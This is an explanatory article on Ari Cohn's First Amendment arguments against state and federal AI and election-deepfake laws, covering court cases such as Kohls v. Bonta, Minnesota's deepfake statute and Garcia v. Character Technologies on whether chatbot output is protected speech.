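# Ari Cohn's First Amendment critique of state AI and deepfake laws

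## Who is Ari Cohn, and what law does his critique rest on?

Ari Cohn is an American lawyer who specializes in the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars government from abridging freedom of speech. He argues that speech made with artificial intelligence (AI) is still speech, so a law against it must pass the same tests as a law against any other speech. He thinks most laws on AI labels, chatbot output and election deepfakes fail those tests. Deepfakes are realistic audio, images or video, made or altered by software, that show people saying or doing things they did not.

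Cohn (2023), in *AI and the Future of our Elections*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee, compared AI to the printing press and the internet and described its effect on political deception as a difference of degree. He has since made arguments about chatbots in a brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit against the company behind a chatbot app. His reasoning also limits his own position, because if using AI doesn't remove protection from speech, it doesn't add any either, and fraud committed with a cloned voice is still fraud. Most of the critique therefore rests on free-speech law that is older than the technology.

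### Career

Cohn has a law degree from Cornell and worked as a litigation associate in the Chicago office of Mayer Brown, a large commercial firm. He then moved to the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), a nonprofit that helped students and faculty in speech disputes with their universities. (It has since broadened its work and renamed itself the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression.) He stayed for nearly six years, according to The Daily Beast's *Ari Cohn* page, and directed its Individual Rights Defense Program. He has also been an attorney in the US Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights. In his own practice he defends people against defamation suits and other litigation that he regards as attempts to silence them.

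In about April 2021, Cohn became the first Free Speech Counsel at TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank that distrusts top-down regulation. TechFreedom said he would cover how the First Amendment applies online and whether websites should be legally liable for the material they host. He held that post when he testified in September 2023. He later returned to FIRE as lead counsel for tech policy, the title given on the *Ari Cohn* page of George Mason University's Center for Assurance Research and Engineering. He was still identified with FIRE in November 2025, when he was a guest on the Tech Policy Podcast's *Free Speech Hypocrites*.

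He returned to TechFreedom in the early summer of 2026. The think tank welcomed him back in an undated newsletter, *First Amendment Gumbo*, which also mentions a brief filed on 29 May 2026, Corbin Barthold's *Brief of Amicus Curiae TechFreedom in Support of Appellee and Affirmance*. By July, TechFreedom's *About* page again listed him as Free Speech Counsel. His colleagues at FIRE and TechFreedom write about the same kinds of law (Barthold's brief attacks a Louisiana age-verification statute), and a position either organization takes is not necessarily a statement by Cohn.

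### Content-based laws and the levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment names only Congress, but the Supreme Court has applied its guarantee of free speech to the states since the 1920s. The amendment restricts only governments, so a social network that removes a deepfake under its own rules violates no one's First Amendment rights. A state that orders the removal has to justify the order in court.

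How much justification a judge will demand for a law restricting speech depends first on whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on false statements about candidates is content-based because an official has to know what the speaker said to tell whether the ban covers it, whereas a nighttime limit on loudspeaker volume applies whatever the speaker says. Cohn starts from the general rule in Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union (2002) that government may not restrict expression because of its content. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that do.

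Strict scrutiny is the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. The government must prove that the law is necessary to a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and uses the least restrictive means of serving it. States seldom have trouble naming an important interest, but they tend to lose on the other requirements. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), for example, California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors with psychological studies that linked such games to aggression. The Court said that a state must identify an actual problem and show a "direct causal link" between the harm and the speech it restricts, and that the studies showed correlation at most. Because California had the burden of proof, the uncertainty in the science counted against it.

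A law is poorly tailored if it is overinclusive, restricting speech that does little or none of the harm, or underinclusive, leaving alone other speech that does the same harm. Underinclusiveness leads judges to doubt that the stated purpose is the real one. California's law was also underinclusive, since it did nothing about violent cartoons or films. In cases about falsehood, the less restrictive alternative is usually counterspeech, which means answering false speech with true speech instead of banning it. The government has to show why counterspeech would not be enough.

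Some laws do survive strict scrutiny. In Burson v. Freeman (1992), the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of polling places. The law covered only a small area and responded to a long history of intimidation at the polls. Most legislatures have much less to support a law against a problem that is only a few years old.

Two other tests are easier for a law to pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs an important interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law, but it doesn't have to choose the least restrictive means. Exacting scrutiny, which applies to some disclosure rules, requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficient government interest. Courts use it on the theory that a duty to disclose doesn't prevent anyone from speaking. In Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission (2010), the Court applied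 this test to uphold a rule that certain political advertisements must name who paid for them. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), it tightened the test by requiring that a disclosure rule also be narrowly tailored.

The choice of test often decides the case, so lawyers on both sides spend much of their effort on it.

### Speech that the First Amendment does not protect

A legislature can avoid these tests by punishing only speech that the Constitution does not protect. The unprotected categories are few and old, and Cohn, following United States v. Stevens (2010), lists defamation, fraud, obscenity, incitement and true threats. In Stevens, the government asked the Court to add depictions of animal cruelty, arguing that their harm outweighed their value. The justices refused to weigh harm against value and instead looked for a historical tradition of leaving such speech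 unprotected. That makes it hard to persuade a court to recognize deepfakes as a new category.

Fraud and defamation are the two categories closest to deceptive AI content, and each has elements that a plaintiff or prosecutor must prove.

Fraud requires that the speaker knowingly made a false statement. The statement must be material, meaning that it would matter to the listener's decision, and the victim must have relied on it and suffered an actual injury as a result. In the classic civil action for deceit, that injury is a loss of money. A scammer who clones a daughter's voice and persuades her father to wire a ransom satisfies every element. Someone who posts a fake clip of a senator to amuse or anger followers may satisfy only the requirement of a knowingly false statement.

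Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, made to someone else with some degree of fault, that injures the person's reputation. Ordinary people usually need to prove only negligence. Public officials and candidates for office must prove "actual malice", which, despite its name, means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court imposed that burden in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) to protect criticism of government. State law treats some accusations, such as that of a serious crime, as defamatory per se, which means the court presumes the injury because it is so obvious.

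Broadly drafted statutes tend to leave out these elements. Massachusetts once had a law against false statements designed to help or hurt a candidate, and defended it by arguing that all such statements were fraud or defamation. The state's highest court disagreed in Commonwealth v. Lucas (2015). The law went beyond fraud because it required no proof that any voter had relied on the statement or been harmed by it. It also went beyond defamation, since it covered claims about ballot questions, which have no reputation to injure, and candidates' false boasts about themselves. Because the law covered speech outside these unprotected categories, the court applied strict scrutiny and struck it down.

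### United States v. Alvarez

In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that false speech has no First Amendment protection simply because it is false. If the Court had accepted that argument, a state could ban deceptive deepfakes without showing that anyone relied on them or that they damaged anyone's reputation, and Cohn's critique would lose most of its force.

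Xavier Alvarez, a member of a water district board in California, lied at a public meeting in 2007 when he said he was a retired marine and held the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to have received any military decoration or medal. They did not have to show that anyone had believed him or that he had gained anything from the lie.

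The government argued that the First Amendment does not protect false statements, and pointed to existing laws that punish them, such as those against fraud and perjury. Six justices rejected the argument. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of them, and Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for himself and Justice Elena Kagan. Both opinions reasoned that the existing laws punish falsehoods that do some further harm. Fraud causes its victim a loss, and perjury and lies to officials interfere with the working of government. The Stolen Valor Act required no such harm. Kennedy added that some false statements are inevitable in open debate, and that a general power to punish lies would give the government an authority to censor that has no precedent in American law.

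The six justices disagreed about which test to apply. Kennedy and the three justices who joined his opinion applied strict scrutiny, as they would to any content-based restriction. They accepted that protecting the medal's honor was a compelling interest. But the government had not shown that lies like Alvarez's directly caused any loss of public respect for the people who had earned the medal, or why counterspeech would fail. The press had exposed Alvarez, and people had ridiculed him online. Kennedy suggested that a public database of recipients would let anyone check such a claim.

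Breyer preferred intermediate scrutiny. He thought that banning false statements about philosophy, religion, history, the social sciences or the arts could easily suppress something of value. He saw less risk in banning false statements about "easily verifiable facts", such as whether someone holds a medal. But he found the Act too broad because it applied to social and family settings, where a boast does hardly any damage, and he thought a narrower law could achieve its purpose. Congress passed a narrower law in 2013, which punishes only those who lie about medals to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

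Justice Samuel Alito and two other justices dissented. They would have held that false statements of this kind have no value that the First Amendment protects.

Six justices therefore accepted the proposition Cohn needs most, that speech does not lose protection just because it is false, but only four agreed that strict scrutiny applies to laws against falsehood. That gives defenders of deepfake laws a serious argument. When no opinion commands a majority, lower courts are supposed to follow the narrowest ground that supports the result (Marks v. United States, 1977), so Breyer's two votes may count for more than Kennedy's four. Cohn replies that courts have since overwhelmingly applied strict scrutiny to laws about the substance of political debate, and have kept Breyer's test for lies about the mechanics of voting. In 2023, for instance, a federal court in New York used Breyer's test in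 a suit over robocalls that warned Black neighborhoods that the police and debt collectors would use the personal information of people who voted by mail.

Breyer saw reasons both for and against regulating political lies. He thought they were more likely than a boast about a medal to change how people act, but he also thought prosecuting them was more dangerous because it could swing an election. He warned that a statute might need significant narrowing before it could apply to politics. A fabricated video of a candidate fits awkwardly into his scheme. Whether the candidate spoke the words is a question of fact, but the video may be hard to check, and its creator may be using it to make a political point.

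### Compelled speech and Section 230

The First Amendment also protects the choice not to speak. Compelled speech is speech that the government forces a person or company to make, such as a required label. In the leading case, from 1943, the Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag and recite the pledge. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets and held that the wish to give voters more information does not by itself justify making a writer add something she would have left out. States have had much more room to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements in commercial advertising since Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985).

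Section 230 is a statute, so Congress can amend or repeal it, unlike the First Amendment. Passed in 1996, it shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If a user posts a defamatory claim on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. The shield has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, and it overrides conflicting state laws. It does not cover material that a service creates itself, even in part. That condition is easy to apply to a message board but much harder to apply to a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to prompts, because the user supplies the prompt and the company's system composes the answer.

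## Can a state ban deceptive AI content about candidates?

Cohn thinks a ban on deceptive content about candidates will almost always fail strict scrutiny, though he accepts that government may punish lies about how, when and where to vote, whatever technology produced them. He made this argument in his September 2023 Senate testimony, which criticized a federal bill, S. 2770, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. California and Minnesota have passed laws with similar definitions, and both have had to defend them in court.

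### The federal bill

S. 2770 would have barred anyone from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio, images or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The material had to appear authentic and either give a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression from the unaltered original or make that person believe that someone had said or done something they had not. Candidates could sue for damages and for a court order to stop the distribution. The bill exempted parody, satire and media outlets that disclosed doubts about the material.

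Senator Amy Klobuchar, lead sponsor of the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, opened the hearing by saying that AI carried significant risks and that the law needed to keep up, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Rules Committee Hearing on AI and Elections*. Shortly before her committee voted on the bill in May 2024, a coalition letter published as TechFreedom's *S. 2770, The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024) called it a sweeping ban on core political speech. The committee approved the bill nine to two. No Republican supported it, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*, and Senator Deb Fischer objected that it would displace state control of elections. The bill never became law.

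Cohn first asks whether S. 2770 covers only fraud and defamation. The bill went beyond fraud because it required no proof that anyone had relied on the fake. To address defamation, its drafters declared every violation defamatory per se. Cohn doubts that Congress can add a category to defamation, which is a matter of state law. He also finds it absurd that if a supporter circulated a fake video that flattered a candidate, the bill would presume harm to the candidate's reputation even though the video improved it.

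### Lies about voting and lies about candidates

Cohn thinks laws against deceiving people about the voting process have a strong constitutional basis because they protect access to the ballot and seldom restrict political opinion. One of his examples is the federal prosecution of Douglass Mackey, who posted messages telling people they could vote by text. A trial judge held in 2023 that the First Amendment allowed the case. An appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy. Cohn sees little need for new AI laws here, since existing laws apply to a lie about polling hours whether it comes from a person or a machine.

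Claims about candidates are different because it is the voters' job to judge them. A state that punishes false claims has to decide what is true in a political argument, often during the campaign.

A recent decision suggests that the first category is less secure than Cohn assumed. Minnesota makes it illegal, within 60 days of an election, to spread information that the speaker knows is materially false and intends to keep someone from voting. Minnesota Voters Alliance, an election-integrity group, wanted to argue publicly that the state constitution bars people on supervised release from voting, although a state statute lets them vote. In August 2026, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, ruled for the group in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*. Judge David Stras (2026), writing for the panel, applied strict scrutiny even though the law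 dealt with voter eligibility. The Supreme Court had remarked in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about procedures. Stras read that remark as allowing such bans only when they are otherwise consistent with the First Amendment.

The Alliance was making a legal argument about a disputed clause, which is very different from telling people to vote on the wrong day. A law limited to false claims about when and where to vote would have a better chance of being upheld, but in the Eighth Circuit it may still have to pass strict scrutiny. Cohn had cited cases that applied intermediate scrutiny, an easier test to meet, to such lies.

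### Is the ban necessary?

Cohn argues that legislatures have not shown a need for such bans. He relies heavily on 281 Care Committee v. Arneson (2014), in which the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false claims about ballot questions in paid political advertising and campaign material. The state offered no empirical evidence and argued that common sense shows false advertising can influence voters and change an election. The court called this conjecture and said it could not justify restricting political speech.

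In 2023 Cohn thought the case for deepfake laws was no better. He said deepfakes had not played a meaningful role in the 2020 election, and wider access to the tools did not show that they would play one in the next. He also doubted that a fake would change many votes, because people in a polarized country distrust material that makes their own candidate look bad. That is a reasonable point about persuasion, but it doesn't cover fakes meant to keep a candidate's supporters from voting.

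### Does it cover too much, or too little?

Cohn's overbreadth argument draws on two rulings against older laws about campaign lies. In Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus (2016), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down an Ohio law against false statements about candidates. The court accepted that Ohio had compelling interests in honest elections, but the law punished trivial lies, such as one about a candidate's shoe size, and applied even months before an election. Massachusetts lost Commonwealth v. Lucas partly because its law covered a heated conversation between two friends. S. 2770 had the same faults, since it applied at any time and to a clip sent to one relative.

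The bill also covered fakes whose message was true. One ad used a fake video of Bo Hines, a Republican who has run for Congress in North Carolina, speaking words he had really written or said. An AI-generated clip of this kind fits the bill's definition because viewers would believe they were watching him say those words on camera, which he had not done. But the ad did not misrepresent his views. A defender of the bill could reply that a fabricated performance still deceives people about tone and setting, and that the sponsor could have put the quotation on the screen instead. Even so, such a clip does much less harm than an invented confession, and the definition treats the two alike.

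Cohn also thinks a government takes a side in an argument when it bans edited clips that express an opinion. In 2012 Mitt Romney's campaign cut a passage from a Barack Obama speech so that he seemed to tell business owners they had not built their businesses. In 2020 Representative Steve Scalise added the words "for police" to an activist's question to Joe Biden about redirecting funding. Both clips misrepresented what was said, but their makers said they fairly conveyed what the other side believed.

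Neither edit needed AI, which is why Cohn complained that S. 2770 covered too little. Campaigns have long deceptively edited material without AI, but the bill did not cover this, and banned only the newer, less proven kind of deception. It also could not reach foreign operatives, who cause much of the worry about election deception. Those operatives might even find it easier to fool voters who believed the law had removed deepfakes.

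A legislature can answer the first complaint by covering every kind of digital editing, as California later did, but the law then restricts more speech and is easier to attack as too broad. Legislatures face a similar problem with fakes that flatter a candidate. Cohn mocked S. 2770 for treating a flattering fake as defamation, but when California banned only fakes likely to harm a candidate, the judge held that this limit discriminated by viewpoint.

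### Counterspeech and silencing lawsuits

Even a narrower ban would have to be the least restrictive means available, and Cohn argued that counterspeech is a less restrictive alternative. Candidates have press officers, supporters and an audience, so they can say that a video is fake and release the original. He saw no obvious reason why counterspeech would work against manual edits but not AI edits.

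This is in some tension with another of his arguments. Cohn argues that deepfakes do not qualify for the intermediate test Breyer proposed in Alvarez for "easily verifiable facts" because they are hard to detect and therefore hard to verify. But a fake that is hard to verify is also hard to rebut, since voters may not know whether to believe a candidate who denies having said something.

Cohn acknowledges that counterspeech may fail when a lie appears just before an election, but he thinks that window is shrinking because corrections can also go viral. In a November 2023 statement, he allowed for a restriction limited to a short period before an election. He also supported a ban on lies about voting procedure and recommended digital literacy education, which teaches people to judge what they see online.

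His last objection is that a candidate could silence critics by filing enough lawsuits, even without winning any of them. In 2023 no tool could reliably determine whether a video was made with AI, so a candidate could have sued over almost any unwelcome clip by alleging that it was a deepfake. S. 2770 let a defendant who won a damages case recover legal fees from an abusive plaintiff, but not when the candidate sought only an injunction.

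### California's two laws

Lawsuits in California tested most of these arguments within a year. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI-generated copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her a diversity hire. He labeled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it on X without the label, and Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal. On 17 September Newsom signed two bills, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes, according to a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble filed their own suits.

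AB 2839 banned distributing digitally created or altered content that a reasonable person would mistake for authentic, if it falsely showed a candidate saying or doing something and was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. The ban began 120 days before an election and, for some content, lasted until 60 days after it. Anyone who received the material could sue, even over a repost. Satire was lawful only with a disclaimer saying it had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody.

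AB 2655 would have required large platforms to take down deepfakes of candidates that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). This requirement applied in the 120 days before an election (Legal Newsline). If a platform failed to comply, candidates, officials and public prosecutors could seek an injunction (Ballotpedia, *AI deepfake policy in California*).

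California Common Cause, a voting-rights group, backed both bills through its technology project. Legislators gave the supporters' reasons in AB 2839's findings, writing that voters would not know which images, audio or video to trust, and that anyone could now fake a candidate taking a bribe or an official admitting that voting machines were insecure. Cohn calls this kind of prediction conjecture, but California, unlike Minnesota in 281 Care, also gave the court expert evidence.

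Judge John A. Mendez, a federal trial judge in Sacramento, blocked AB 2839 with a preliminary injunction on 2 October 2024, comparing the law to a hammer used where a scalpel was needed (Mealey's, *Judge Grants Injunction*). He struck the law down in August 2025. Both sides agreed that at least strict scrutiny applied. The California Attorney General (2025) argued that the law reached only content posing as an authentic record, and that lies meant to manipulate voters cause legal injury much as fraud does. The privacy group EPIC supported the state in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025). It compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 was broader.

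Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, rejected the comparisons for the reasons Cohn had given about S. 2770. The law required only a likelihood of harm, not reliance or actual injury. He also thought letting any recipient sue would encourage malicious suits and allow almost anyone to act as a censor.

Mendez did, however, find that California had a compelling interest in regulating deepfakes, and he accepted its expert's evidence that they can affect how people vote or whether they vote. The law failed because the state had less restrictive options. It could rely on suits under existing law for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. It could also limit the ban to false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, which is roughly where Cohn draws the line, or allow only candidates who were actually harmed to sue.

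Mendez also listed counterspeech as an alternative, and the evidence on it conflicted. The state's expert said that political deepfakes are memorable and spread too fast for government to counteract. The challengers' expert said that people were already checking claims with Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, and Grok, X's chatbot. Mendez concluded that California had no substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail. People's use of these tools does not show that corrections arrive in time, but the state had the burden of proof.

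Mendez treated the satire disclaimer as a separate violation. California argued that the requirement deserved an easier test because it only required disclosure, as campaign-finance rules do. Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the state was dictating words inside a creative work. The required text was so large that it could fill the whole screen in many videos, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state also could not argue that viewers would recognize Kohls's ad as a joke anyway, because it had told the court earlier that a voter could have taken the video for real.

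Mendez blocked AB 2655 on a different ground. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, held that Section 230, a federal statute, overrides the state law. It barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble. In the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California then agreed not to enforce the law against any other online service. That agreement ends if an appeals court throws out the judgment. Because Mendez did not decide X and Rumble's First Amendment claims, the AB 2655 ruling supports Cohn's conclusion but not his constitutional reasoning.

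California appealed the AB 2655 judgment to the Ninth Circuit, where Cahill (2026), X's law firm, filed its answering brief in March 2026. Cohn, then at FIRE, was counsel on the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), which urged the court to affirm. The Liberty Justice Center's *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* (2026) announced another brief on the same side.

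### Minnesota's criminal law

Minnesota's law is harsher because it can send people to jail. As passed in 2023, it applied to anyone who shared a deepfake without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, if they knew or reasonably should have known it was a deepfake. It originally covered the 90 days before an election. A 2024 amendment extended it to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the absentee voting period. The law has no exception for parody.

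A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to FindLaw. Another within five years carries up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Since 2024, a state or local candidate who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or office. Kohls's lawyers argue that this could overturn the voters' choice.

Kohls challenged the law together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for it and later reposted Musk's unlabeled copy of the Harris video. They lost their request for a preliminary injunction in January 2025 and again on appeal in February 2026, but neither court decided whether the law violates the First Amendment. Writing for the Eighth Circuit in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), Chief Judge Steven Colloton agreed with the trial judge that Kohls lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. Kohls labels his videos as parody, so a reasonable person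 would not take them for fact and the law does not cover them. Franson had standing because her repost carried no label, but she lost because she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for emergency relief.

This reading protects a satirist only as long as the label stays attached. Users reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and the court noted evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had found it realistic. In a petition for rehearing, Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the label the court relied on was in the video's title, not in the video itself. The Eighth Circuit denied the petition. The case is now on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X, according to the firm's page *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024, since updated).

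X's suit has not produced a First Amendment ruling either. In July 2025 the trial judge, Laura Provinzino, paused X's constitutional claims while the Kohls appeal was pending, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports. In December she dismissed its Section 230 claim for lack of standing because X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes intending to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X has amended its complaint, and Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked the judge to dismiss that version too, Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports.

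Minnesota will have difficulty defending its deepfake law when a court reaches the First Amendment question. In Voters Alliance, Stras reaffirmed 281 Care, held that Breyer's opinion in Alvarez does not control, and said any regulation of false political speech must pass strict scrutiny. He also objected that the voting-lies statute let private parties sue and let judges forbid speech in advance, with only a reasonable basis to expect a violation. The deepfake law also lets officials, candidates and the people depicted seek injunctions. Minnesota can still argue that a fabricated recording is easier to define than a false claim and harder to rebut.

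### Evidence from later elections

Cohn's claim that deepfakes had done no demonstrated harm was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall that used an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. Mendez cited the call as an actual case of deception.

The call was a lie meant to keep people from voting, so it is the kind of speech Cohn thinks can be regulated. The case gives mixed support to his view that existing law is enough. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the call, $6 million under rules against falsified caller ID. But in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

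There is less evidence that fakes about candidates change votes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, then both at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They concluded that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI, which supports Cohn's point about ordinary editing. But they studied how people used the technology, so their findings can't show how many viewers believed a given fake or changed their vote because of it.

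Two experts for Minnesota told the court that counterspeech could not adequately answer deepfakes, the issue that had decided the AB 2839 case in California. One of them, the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, had used ChatGPT in drafting his declaration and cited an article that did not exist. Provinzino excluded the declaration because the false citations had damaged its credibility.

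## Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Cohn thinks a chatbot's output is protected speech, and he gave his reasons in a brief he wrote and signed for FIRE (2025) in Garcia v. Character Technologies. The question is harder than the one about election deepfakes because a person chooses to post a fake video, while a chatbot generates its reply on the spot and nobody at the company reads it before the user does.

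### Judge Conway's ruling

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with AI characters on the app Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google for wrongful death, negligence and defective product design, among other claims.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users have a right to receive what the chatbots produce. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) declined to dismiss the suit on that ground. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men barred from buying beer. But the company first had to show that the output was speech, and she wrote that it had failed to explain "why words strung together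 by an LLM are speech". It had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were similar.

Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a Supreme Court case about state laws that restricted how social networks moderate posts. The majority explained that choosing and ranking posts is protected editorial activity. An algorithm written to remove posts that take a particular position carries out a human decision, but Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company tells an LLM to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the model to work out which posts are hateful. She left the question open. Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled that LLM's output. She was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at that stage of the case, but she did not rule either way.

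### Whose speech is it?

A defendant usually cannot appeal a ruling like this until the case is over. Character Technologies asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal, and Cohn's brief, filed on 23 June 2025, supported the request.

Cohn first argues that arranging words to convey an intelligible message is about as clear an example of speech as there is. Conway herself had written that speech communicates ideas and has a message even when the message is unclear. Cohn adds that the First Amendment's basic principles do not change when a new medium appears, as the Supreme Court said in Brown, a case about video games.

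Critics reply that an LLM has no ideas to communicate. Anika Collier Navaroli takes this view in *Does AI have speech rights?*, a July 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review. She draws on a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described language models as stitching words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Garcia's complaint quotes the same article.

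Cohn argues that the rights belong to the chatbot's developer and user. The developer expresses itself by building the model, and the user does so by prompting it and steering the conversation. Conway had noted that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, citing a case about a talking cat. Cohn replied that no one had said it was. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) likewise treats AI as nonhuman but thinks restrictions on it can raise First Amendment problems when they affect human speakers or audiences.

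The user's claim is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on what happened inside the model. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) points out that the foreign governments sending it had doubtful First Amendment claims. The recipients won on the basis of their own rights. On this reasoning, a court only has to ask whether the words meant something to the reader.

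TechFreedom's main paper on the subject, Corbin Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), also puts the audience first. It was published while Cohn was still at FIRE. Barthold says readers who dislike corporate speech can ignore the developer's rights and still accept the argument. He cites Smith v. California (1959), in which the Supreme Court would not hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because such liability would lead him to stock fewer books and leave the public with less to read.

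In the brief, Cohn puts more emphasis on developers' rights and criticizes Conway for overlooking them. That criticism is a little unfair, because the defendants had raised only the rights of users, as Cohn concedes in a footnote.

### Are training choices enough?

Cohn next argues that the First Amendment protects making speech as well as publishing it. He cites a 2010 decision in which the Ninth Circuit refused to separate the process of writing or painting from the finished essay or artwork. In 2022 the Tenth Circuit warned that a government could otherwise avoid the Constitution by "damming the source of speech". Cohn acknowledges contrary decisions, including one in which the D.C. Circuit gave the creation of speech less protection in traditional public forums.

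These cases would help a developer fight a law about what text it may use to train a model. But they involved people making things, so they do not establish that a sentence generated by a model is anyone's expression. To argue that it is, Cohn points to how developers build an LLM. They select the training text, reinforce some kinds of answer and fine-tune the model until it behaves as they want. He compares them to the organizers of a Boston parade who, in Hurley (1995), won the right to decide which groups could march. If a developer has trained a model on what to treat as hateful, Cohn sees no important difference between that model and the simpler algorithm Barrett thought was protected. He also notes that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the answer "might" be different for AI.

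Developers choose a chatbot's tendencies rather than its particular sentences, which makes it harder to treat the output as their speech. Cohn quotes Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard, a 2025 ruling in favor of video game makers, which applied the First Amendment because the algorithms produced words and images "its human creators intended". Character Technologies could hardly say that it intended everything its characters told Sewell, and saying so would make Garcia's negligence case easier.

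Barthold thinks a test based on human choice is unworkable. He notes that Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and that a librarian does not know every opinion on the shelves. He also points to Google's image generator, which produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google for the slant, and Google changed it. The episode is good evidence that developers control a model's general outlook, and therefore that a law dictating it would interfere with their expression. It is weaker evidence about a single reply that the developer neither foresaw nor wanted.

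### Can something that is not speech defame?

Cohn next argues from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Defamation requires a false statement, so if a chatbot's output is not speech, it cannot defame anyone. Yet people were already suing for defamation over chatbot output. In Walters v. OpenAI, a radio host sued after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. Two days before Conway's ruling, a Georgia judge decided the case for OpenAI under ordinary defamation rules. She found that the output had no defamatory meaning, that OpenAI was not at fault and that the host could recover no damages.

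The activist Robby Starbuck is also suing Google over statements generated by its AI tools. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines a theory Starbuck has offered for proving actual malice. That dispute makes sense only if AI output can convey a false statement about someone.

The argument shows that it is inconsistent to deny that output is speech while suing over what it means. It does not settle how much protection the output gets, and Dobson Santiago notes that the court in Walters never reached that question. Cohn also cites the 2024 injunction in Kohls v. Bonta, where the court assumed that AI-made election videos are speech. But Kohls had selected and published his video, so the case is a poor guide to replies that no person has reviewed.

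### What could the government censor?

Cohn warns that if output is not speech, the First Amendment would not stop government from controlling what a chatbot may tell people. In his brief, he imagines a ban on AI systems that criticize officials, and a student researching military integration who finds that government has made every model omit notable servicewomen and the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black pilots of the Second World War. He also suggests that incumbents could stop AI tools from producing campaign materials, which would hurt challengers who cannot afford staff. On FIRE's *Tech check*, a July 2025 podcast, he added the example of a ban on any mention of the wartime internment of Japanese Americans.

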